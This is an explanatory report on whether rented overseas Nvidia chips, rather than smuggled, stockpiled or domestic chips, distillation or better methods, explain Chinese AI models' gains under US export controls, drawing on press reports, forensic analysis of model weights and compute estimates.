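# Does rented overseas computing power explain the rapid gains of Chinese AI models?

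## What has to be explained, and the possible explanations

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it has tightened the restrictions several times. Chinese companies have nonetheless kept releasing AI models that come within months of the best American ones. One reason may be that many of them rent advanced Nvidia chips they cannot buy, using them over the internet in data centres outside China, most often in Southeast Asia. American officials, analysts and the developers disagree about how much of China's progress depends on this rented capacity. Other possible explanations are Chinese-designed chips, American chips that reached China legally or through smugglers, better methods, and training on the output of American models.

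### The gains

Two episodes set off most of the debate. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model called V3, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights of both models (the learned numbers that make up a model), so anyone could download and run them. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, R1 wiped $1 trillion off American markets, and Nvidia briefly lost 17% of its value. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found R1 had briefly matched the best American system in February 2025.

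The second episode came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 beat the leading American models of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute nevertheless concluded that China had caught up at the frontier, as the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. An editorial in the state-run People's Daily, *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), was more reserved and conceded that the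 United States still led in closed models, chips and talent.

Another Beijing developer, Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), also had success with GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, and GLM-5.3, released in August.

### How large the gap is, and how to compute it

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese models as the number of months since the best American models reached the level that the best Chinese models have now. The research institute Epoch AI calculates this from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For each day, it takes the score of the best Chinese model available and finds the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap is the time since that date.

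At the end of 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the top Chinese score, 145.3. The first American model to beat that by more than the one-point tolerance was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April 2025. The gap on 31 December was therefore the time since o3's release, about eight and a half months. Measured this way, the gap grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops suddenly. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, it ranged from four to 14 months, with a mean of seven.

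The scores are uncertain, so a gap of "seven months" is approximate. Epoch AI's interval for Qwen3-Max ran from about 140 to 153, which includes the scores of both o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after o3.

A simpler method measures the lag only on release day. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb (2026) counts the time from when a proprietary model first reached a given score to the release of the model that matched it. GLM-5.2 equalled GPT-5.4, which puts it 3.4 months behind. But release day is when a model's lag is smallest, and the figure leaves out how far the frontier had moved since GPT-5.4. Fable 5 already scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 on the same index.

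The choice of tests matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on benchmarks with published questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions, according to the Hindustan Times article. He suspects that Chinese developers tailor their models to the published tests, possibly without meaning to. The pattern has exceptions. GLM-5.2 was a year behind on one private test of common sense, but it outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a new office-work exam that it could not have trained for.

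Most estimates for 2026 put the gap at four to seven months. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, lagged by an average of four months from January to May. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills alone, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents that figure as a gap in general intelligence. About half a year is a fair working figure for the general gap, give or take a few months.

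China appears to have fallen further behind in the newest scores. On the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. In June, Fable 5 scored 60 and GLM-5.2 scored 51. Part of the apparent widening is real, since American developers released much stronger models in the autumn. But Artificial Analysis also changed its tests, and Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models did slightly worse on the additions. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the older version, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. The 13-point fall from that score to China's best in November reflects the changed tests rather than a loss of ability.

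Even a steady gap needs explaining. American models improved very quickly over these years, so Chinese models that stayed half a year behind must have improved at about the same speed, and their developers had far fewer advanced chips.

### Compute and the unit that counts it

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. Developers use it in three main ways. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the longest stage, a model learns from a very large body of data. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

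The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Qian, a researcher at GovAI, cites these figures to argue that raw data gives China little advantage. The shift also makes it harder to say where a model "was trained", because the two stages can run on different chips in different countries.

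Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. American export rules use a similar measure, total processing performance. The National Law Review lists scores of about 15,800 for an H100 and 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200, so 10,000 B200s count as roughly 23,000 H100e.

The H100e is a convenient unit, but it measures arithmetic speed and leaves out most of what else makes a chip useful. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it matches the H100's arithmetic speed, though its memory is considerably larger and also faster. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, counts as only about 0.15 H100e, yet its memory delivers around 4 terabytes a second, against 3.35 for the H100. A model writes its answer one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read a large part of the model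 from memory while doing relatively little arithmetic. Memory speed therefore often limits the speed of inference, where an H20 can keep up with an H100. Fast memory also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts.

Networking is another omission. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. The gap between Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT and Nvidia's Rubin R200 varies widely with what is measured. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, the Nvidia chip has at least 17 times the low-precision arithmetic speed, about five times the memory bandwidth, and only 1.3 times the link speed. These ratios don't account for software. Most AI code relies on Nvidia's CUDA platform, so a developer that moves to Huawei chips has to port its code to Huawei's alternative, CANN,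 and find the faults that the move introduces.

### Where the chips come from

A Chinese developer has four ways to get compute. It can import American chips that the export rules allow at the time, buy smuggled ones, use domestic chips (those designed by Huawei and other Chinese companies), or rent chips abroad from a non-Chinese owner. Renting inside the United States has also been lawful, but Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese companies prefer third countries, where American intelligence agencies have less power to watch them.

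The routes open to Chinese companies have changed over time. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to sell China chips that combined high arithmetic speed with fast links. This stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the company responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 BIS removed the link-speed test, so the controls covered those chips too. It also restricted exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, without stating whether this covered renting. Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20. The Trump administration banned those sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision within months. In May 2025 the administration also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to cap chip exports to most of the world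 and put some limits on cloud access, before companies had to comply. In 2026 it approved sales of the far stronger H200, but met resistance from Beijing, which was pressing Chinese companies to adopt domestic chips and whose response Tan calls lukewarm. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts renting itself, and BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already prohibited it.

Because of this history, many of the chips held in China are American, so Chinese developers can use American chips without renting them overseas. Some companies bought A800s, H800s and H20s while they could, and others acquired banned chips through smugglers. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s. Evidence that a developer trained in China is therefore not evidence that it used Huawei chips, nor does its use of Nvidia chips establish that it rented them. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export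 controls* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, attributed Kimi K3's training to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand.

The term "domestic" can be misleading, because Chinese companies have had chips they designed made at foreign foundries. The National Law Review lists this as a way around the controls, alongside renting and smuggling.

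### The rival explanations

Those who stress rented chips argue that it makes little sense for the United States to forbid the sale of a chip but allow the rental of its computing power. Mike Lawler, the congressman behind a bill to control remote access, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. Tan judges that Alibaba and ByteDance have relied primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. He also notes the main objection, that the rentals are too small. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech, for instance, reached about 2,300 Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one from scratch.

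Others hold that China has learned to do without American hardware. A post on Hugging Face's *GLM-5* credits Zhipu with building one of the leading open models on domestic chips. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill in tuning models for the hardware available in the country. But his explanation would apply equally well if that hardware were American chips such as H800s and H20s. Leaked remarks to investors by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, are strong evidence against the domestic-chip account. He complained that Huawei could supply only a small part of what he needed, and he expected the shortage to last at least three years.

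Fewer people publicly argue that stockpiled and smuggled chips explain the gains, perhaps because neither government benefits much from making that argument. The evidence is that capable Nvidia chips were legal to import for long periods and that there are signs of a large illicit trade. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia alone.

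Another possible explanation is the skill of Chinese researchers and the methods they use. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Zhipu is very good at building models and probably uses its compute far more efficiently than OpenAI or Anthropic. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, just over a quarter of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. It uses the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further post-training. The article adds that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while American companies take months. If so, Chinese models appear to be catching up partly because they are released sooner, and the American lead is larger among unreleased models than among public ones.

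Qian doubts that talent gives China an edge over the United States. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, and Chinese salaries are roughly an eighth of those at the American laboratories. But her objection concerns whether China will overtake the United States, and a smaller group of able people may be enough to follow closely. Zhipu's own statement is harder to reconcile with the efficiency account. The company says that it used more tasks and "more compute spent training on them", so its better post-training also took more computing power.

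The last possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Kratsios and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both call it stealing. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* finds it very likely that GLM-5.2 learned heavily from Anthropic's Claude Opus, and warns that distilled models do better on benchmarks than on less common tasks, so the true gap is wider than benchmark scores suggest. The People's Daily editorial rejects the charge and attributes K3 to architectures and training methods that Moonshot developed itself. Interconnects considers distillation a minor factor, because a developer cannot use another model's answers to copy the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning or the systems that run them at scale. But it reports that Chinese developers seem to be buying such tasks from American data companies.

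These explanations are more compatible than their proponents tend to suggest. A developer can distil an American model and then run reinforcement learning on rented chips, while using its older H20 chips at home to serve users. Distillation and better methods reduce, but do not eliminate, the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability.

### Three senses of "explains"

People who argue about whether rented compute explains Chinese progress often have different questions in mind.

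One question is where the developer trained each model. A press report or company disclosure can sometimes settle this. The answer may differ for pretraining and post-training, and it does not show whether the developer could have trained the model elsewhere.

Another question is what share of compute was rented, and the answer depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose a company controls 100,000 H100e and rents 20,000 of them abroad. It does all its frontier training on the rented chips and serves its users from the rest. Rented chips then make up 20% of its total compute and 100% of its frontier training compute. Both figures are correct, but they lead to opposite conclusions about policy.

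The third question is how far behind the models would be without the rented chips. It is the one that matters most for judging export controls, and no count of chips can answer it directly. A simple model gives some idea of the sizes involved. Assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor *g* each year, and that a developer loses a share *s* of its compute. If it waits for better methods to make up the loss, the delay in years is

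ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln *g*.

If *g* is 3, a value chosen only for illustration, losing 20% of compute causes a delay of about two and a half months, losing half causes a delay of between seven and eight months, and losing 80% causes a delay of almost a year and a half. The delay grows much faster than the share of compute lost.

The company in the example could make the delay shorter than the formula suggests by moving its training onto the best chips it holds in China and giving some users slower service. Other effects would lengthen the delay. Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a developer with fewer chips may see its own *g* fall, and chips that are adequate for inference may work poorly in a large training run.

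## Reports on where individual developers train their models

Chinese developers disclose little about where they train their models. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, for example, omits the number and type of chips used for pretraining, as Wallstreetcn points out in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Most of the evidence comes from journalists, who rely on anonymous sources, company filings and the occasional leaked contract. Many of their reports concern research or inference, and evidence that a company rents chips does not prove that it trained a particular model on them.

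### How a rental works

A Chinese company rents computing power from a firm outside China that can buy Nvidia's chips. The firm is often a "neocloud", a cloud company that specialises in buying Nvidia chips and renting out their capacity, as Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) explains. The neocloud owns the servers and houses them in a data centre, and the Chinese company usually works on them over the internet. According to Tan, much of the capacity being built in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. Until the American rule of November 2026, companies generally treated these leases as legal because the chips neither belonged to a Chinese company nor entered China.

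*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes one training job. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. Their employer, which the article does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so 300 would hold about 2,400. The engineers loaded the data, trained the model and flew home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

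The company flew its data in suitcases because it expected an internet transfer to take months. That is plausible for an ordinary connection, since 80 terabytes takes about 74 days at 100 megabits a second. On a dedicated line of 10 gigabits a second it takes about 18 hours, so a company with a good enough line does not need to fly its data. Bringing the trained model back is faster. Even Kimi K3, which takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, would take about 75 minutes on the 10-gigabit line.

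The work beforehand was a bigger burden, as the engineers spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program because they knew that large changes would be difficult once the data had left China. The company had first used the data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, so it registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. Malaysia's government responded to the article by checking its account, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

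Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a data centre operator is renting chips to Chinese companies or smuggling them into China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). It rents computing power to Chinese companies, but American authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Megaspeed denies this. If the suspicion is correct, even a well-documented sale to a Malaysian data centre does not prove that the chips stayed there.

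### Alibaba and ByteDance

The most direct report on where leading models are trained concerns Alibaba and ByteDance. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a republished Financial Times article from November 2025, reported that both companies were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter. These sources said that training abroad had increased steadily since the H20 ban of April 2025. A data centre operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" for companies that needed the best chips. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to requests for comment.

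This is good evidence that the two companies train frontier models abroad, but the article doesn't give chip counts, name data centres or specify which stages of training took place there. Tan's judgement that both companies relied primarily on chips in Southeast Asia for their most advanced models goes further than the article does. The article also reports that Chinese companies serve their overseas customers from the same region and increasingly use Chinese-made chips for inference.

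More is known about the size of ByteDance's rentals. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was planning a cluster of about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, a neocloud that investors set up in late 2023. The cluster would amount to about 82,000 H100e. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. ByteDance wanted the cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet customer demand worldwide. The research and development may well include training large models, but the stated purpose does not establish whether ByteDance would train its main Doubao models there.

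Most of this capacity was still only planned when the Journal reported it, so the Blackwell cluster cannot explain any ByteDance model from 2025. Aolani had leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025, but it told the newspaper that it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. The planned cluster would cost about $70,000 per chip. At that price, $100 million would buy about 1,400 chips, but H100s are cheaper, so Aolani may have had a few thousand. Initial payments for the Blackwell cluster had reportedly been made, though it was unclear who was financing the purchase. ByteDance was also in talks to use more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, or about 16,000 H100e.

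ByteDance's largest source of chips abroad may be the American cloud company Oracle, which supplies them in the Malaysian state of Johor. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) of SemiAnalysis credit Oracle's relationship with ByteDance for turning Johor into the world's second-largest AI hub. The ByteDance-Oracle cluster there is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's remote compute (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*).

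Public evidence on its size is indirect. DayOne, the international arm of China's GDS Holdings, is one of the main data centre operators in Johor. Its largest customer is ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025), and its second largest is Oracle, according to The Edge Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the computing power at one of DayOne's Johor campuses. The estimate rises from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October, which is about seven times the Aolani plan. However, Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and ByteDance could be DayOne's largest customer without using most of this campus. ByteDance also operates more than a dozen AI apps, so some of whatever computing power it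 uses in Johor probably goes to inference.

### Tencent

Tencent's arrangement in Japan is the best documented of the large rentals, but its purpose is the least clear. The chips belong to Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure. Benzinga (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Datasection has B200s near Osaka and rents out their computing power. Datasection had announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney, for use by one of the world's largest cloud providers. According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, a person who learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan identified the customer as Tencent.

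The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Tencent's contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered "a significant portion" of the 15,000 B200s. Accounts of the deal sometimes overstate it. Tan, for example, writes that Tencent obtained access to 15,000 B200s for $1.2 billion. If Tencent had all 15,000, it would have about 34,000 H100e.

Datasection's accounts support the claim that it depends on one large customer. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that almost all the company's revenue from AI infrastructure, 30.5 billion yen in the financial year to March 2026, came through an intermediary called NauNau Japan. Datasection says confidentiality obligations prevent it from naming the customer behind NauNau. None of these sources establishes whether Tencent trains models on the chips, uses them for inference or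 resells the capacity to its own cloud customers.

### Moonshot

Accounts conflict over how Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model that set off the dispute over rented chips in the summer of 2026. Days after its release, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 Blackwell chips and had accessed GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*. His use of "likely" suggests that he knew more about Moonshot's access to the chips than about what it did with them.

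Bloomberg then reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. The chips were from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The Next Web reported that several sources said they were H200s. Alibaba told Reuters the H200 claim was "completely groundless" but did not deny renting Nvidia chips to Moonshot.

The location of the 20,000 chips is unclear. Chinese cloud companies sometimes rent foreign-owned chips abroad and lease the capacity to customers in China, so a contract between two Chinese companies may involve chips in another country. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* supposes that the cluster was in Thailand, but Bloomberg treated the cluster as separate from Moonshot's Blackwell chips. A person familiar with the company told Bloomberg that Moonshot could also get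 Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rented or bought them.

CNBC reported in November 2026, citing four anonymous sources, that Moonshot had also discussed renting Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe, in clusters of 8,000 or more. Two of the sources said it mainly wanted the chips for inference, and one knew of interest in training as well, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. No source said the parties had reached a deal. The emphasis on inference fits Moonshot's decision at the time of K3's release to stop taking new subscriptions so it could keep serving existing users.

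One source said Moonshot would have had to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, because operators and their lenders wanted protection in case the United States banned such rentals. Nvidia was also reportedly telling cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*).

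Moonshot may have been paying far more than this to rent chips inside China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report on financing documents for 32 servers of Blackwell B300s in the western city of Qingyang. The contract was worth 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going American rate. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. If the documents are accurate, the deal covered only about 256 chips, but a price that high would help explain why a company prefers to rent abroad.

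### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, the main counterexample, trained its models in China, according to the Financial Times article that placed Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in Southeast Asia. People familiar with the company said it had built up a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the American bans took effect and was working with Huawei on the next generation of Chinese chips.

In late 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was also training on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, which had gone to data centres in Southeast Asia before being moved to China. In both accounts DeepSeek trained in China, and no foreign rentals by the company have been reported. V3 and R1, the models that first convinced many people that China was catching up, are therefore strong evidence that a Chinese developer could come close to the frontier without renting compute overseas, at least in early 2025.

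### Traces of the hardware in the models

In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, reported finding traces of the training hardware in the published weights of Chinese models. His results are relevant to several of the press reports.

Before training starts, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. It generates them from a single starting number, the seed, and divides the work among parallel threads on a chip. The division depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 48 workers share the job, the first fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if there are 40, the first fills 1, 41 and 81. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on a different type of chip.

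Training changes nearly all these numbers but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for those that reproduced the unchanged numbers, then tested the matches on weights he had left out of the search. He also ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of the 469 rows of numbers he had selected from DeepSeek's V4-Flash, while a Hopper H100 reproduced the unchanged numbers in the older V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's numbers. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows tested.

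DePue matched six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Blackwell chips. Specially configured AMD chips could produce the same pattern, but according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the researchers ruled this out for V4-Flash and considered it very unlikely for the other five.

The match identifies only the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could create them on one machine and train on another, but it would have little reason to, since training software normally creates them on the cluster where the run begins. The weights also don't reveal where the chip was. Mahadik points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies may have used Blackwells remotely in countries such as Malaysia, to which Nvidia could export them.

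In November, DePue matched Moonshot's K3 to either the GB200 or the GB300, which supports Kratsios, who had named the GB300 in July. The match is harder to reconcile with the report that Moonshot trained K3 on Hopper chips from Alibaba. Both could be true if Moonshot used Blackwells for pretraining and Hoppers for post-training or experiments, but no source has reported that it did.

V3 matches Nvidia's Hopper generation, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it trained on H800s, which are Hopper chips. But V4-Flash and V4-Pro match Blackwells, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. A stockpile from before the bans therefore cannot account for V4, and DeepSeek must have used either smuggled chips, as The Information reported, or chips abroad. Smuggling is the better-supported explanation, because there is a specific report of it and none of a rental. DeepSeek is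 thus a strong counterexample to the overseas rental explanation for V3 and R1, and a weaker one for V4.

DePue also found that the latest models he examined from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu still carried traces of Hopper chips, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. This doesn't show where Alibaba trained its model, since it could have used Hoppers in China or rented them abroad. For Tencent, it suggests that its model did not begin training on the Blackwells in Japan. The trace in Zhipu's model casts doubt on the claim that the company trains on Chinese-made chips.

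### Whether distance prevents training abroad

According to ChinaTalk's estimate, even if Chinese companies rent many chips abroad, "latency requirements" (limits on the delay in sending data) probably prevent them from using those chips for large training runs. A reader replied in the comments that the delay between China and an overseas data centre should not be an obstacle to training, and that restrictions on exporting Chinese user data were probably more important.

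The links between chips are the ones that have to be fast, because the chips exchange results at every step of a training run. Nvidia developed its own connection, NVLink, for this purpose, and Epoch AI describes it as more than ten times faster than the PCIe 4.0 standard that Huawei's Ascend 910C uses.

All this traffic stays inside the data centre. The engineers in Beijing send the data once, start the run, watch its progress and copy the model back. Johor is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, and a signal in optical fibre needs at least 45 milliseconds to go there and back. Real connections take longer, but an engineer checking on a run that lasts weeks would hardly notice the delay.

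Distance would be a problem if a company tried to combine chips in Beijing and Johor into a single cluster. In the simplest arrangement, each site would hold a copy of the model, and the two would exchange their corrections to every parameter after each step. For a model the size of K3, each exchange would mean sending about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which would take 75 minutes on a line of 10 gigabits a second. Over a run of 50,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take more than seven years. Faster lines and methods that exchange results less often would reduce the problem, but keeping the whole run in one place is much easier.

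The objection is therefore sound if it means that a company cannot use all the chips it rents in several countries as one machine. Datasection's 15,000 chips, for example, are split between Osaka and Sydney. But a single site can be large enough for training. The Aolani cluster would do arithmetic about four times as fast as the 20,000 Hopper chips on which Moonshot reportedly trained K3.

China's restrictions on exporting data limit some kinds of training. According to the Financial Times article, Chinese technology companies may not move private data out of the country, so they have to customise models with Chinese clients' data in China. The same should apply to post-training on conversations with Chinese users. But pretraining depends mainly on public text and code, and developers can create tasks for reinforcement learning without private data. The restrictions therefore do little to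 stop developers from doing the most compute-intensive parts of training abroad. They are a greater obstacle to serving Chinese users from abroad, because any question a user types may contain personal information.

Renting also has more ordinary drawbacks. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia’s Rubin GPU in the cloud* mentions limited allocations, queues and little freedom to customise the system, and cites insiders who found renting Blackwells costly and awkward. A company with a long lease on a dedicated cluster avoids the queues. A smaller developer that rents a few hundred servers for a single job has less room for failed runs. Experiments suffer most, because researchers need to change their data and code often, and eight weeks of preparation, though tolerable before one large run, is too long to repeat before every small one.

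### What the reports establish

The table compares the named overseas arrangements. It omits Oracle's cluster in Johor because no source separates ByteDance's share from the rest. It also omits Moonshot's 20,000 chips from Alibaba because their location is unknown. In the conversions to H100e, all Blackwells count as B200s.

| Developer and place | Chips | H100e | Reported use | Status when reported |
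|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia | Not stated | Unknown | Training latest models | In use, November 2025 |
| ByteDance with Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | 82,000 | Research and overseas customers | Planned, March 2026 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | Over 7,000 | 16,000 | Not stated | In talks, March 2026 |
| Tencent with Datasection, Japan and Australia | Much of 15,000 | Up to 34,000 | Not stated | Under contract, December 2025 |
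| Moonshot, Thailand | Not stated | Unknown | "Likely" training | In use, July 2026 |
| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 or more | 18,000 or more | Mainly inference | No known deal, November 2026 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,000 | Training for finance and science | In use, November 2025 |
| Unnamed developer, Malaysia | About 2,400 | Unknown | Training | Run completed, 2025 |

These reports leave little doubt that Chinese companies train models abroad. But the reports about training leading models give no chip counts, and the largest counts come from deals that had another purpose or no stated purpose. This evidence is not enough to calculate what share of training compute is rented, because it includes neither the rented amount nor the total.

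The number of news stories is also a poor guide to how much Chinese AI training runs on rented overseas chips. Reporters are more likely to cover a Chinese company that gets access to banned chips than one that trains on H800s it bought legally in 2023, so the press probably gives too much weight to rentals and smuggling. But customers who rent through shell companies and intermediaries try to avoid publicity, and some large rentals may never have been reported.

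Kimi K3 is the closest to a documented case of a leading published model trained on rented chips abroad. An American official said Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, and DePue's analysis indicates that K3 began on a GB200 or GB300. But evidence that K3 was trained on the chips in Thailand is missing, and Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring its own servers, which it could have used instead.

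## Counting the chips China owns and rents

Cloud companies do not disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, and nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved into China. Analysts therefore make their own estimates of China's compute. Most put the rented part at around a million H100e, but they disagree much more about the total, so their estimates of the rented share range from about a fifth to more than a third.

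### A count by source

In April 2026 ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria published a count that tries to cover every way China gets compute. He estimated legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented chips separately, then added them up. The table gives his figures and each source's share of the total.

| Source | Median, H100e | Range, H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
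| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented chips | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

By this count, China's compute comes in roughly equal parts from rented chips, domestic chips and American chips held in China. Rented chips are the largest single source. Domestic chips make up 32%, as do legal and smuggled imports of American chips combined.

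Zakaria is most confident about the legal imports, because the sellers are public companies whose filings reveal much about their Chinese sales. H20s make up nearly half of this compute. China bought about 1.5 million of them, but they count as only 224,000 H100e. China also bought 116,000 H800s before October 2023, and each counts as one H100e. Since the H20 is a good chip for inference, the count understates the legal imports' capacity to serve users.

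Huawei accounts for about 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e from domestic chips, and nine smaller designers account for the rest. These figures use the makers' stated speeds, and Zakaria considers it an open question whether the chips reach those speeds in practice. He also did not subtract burned-out chips of any kind.

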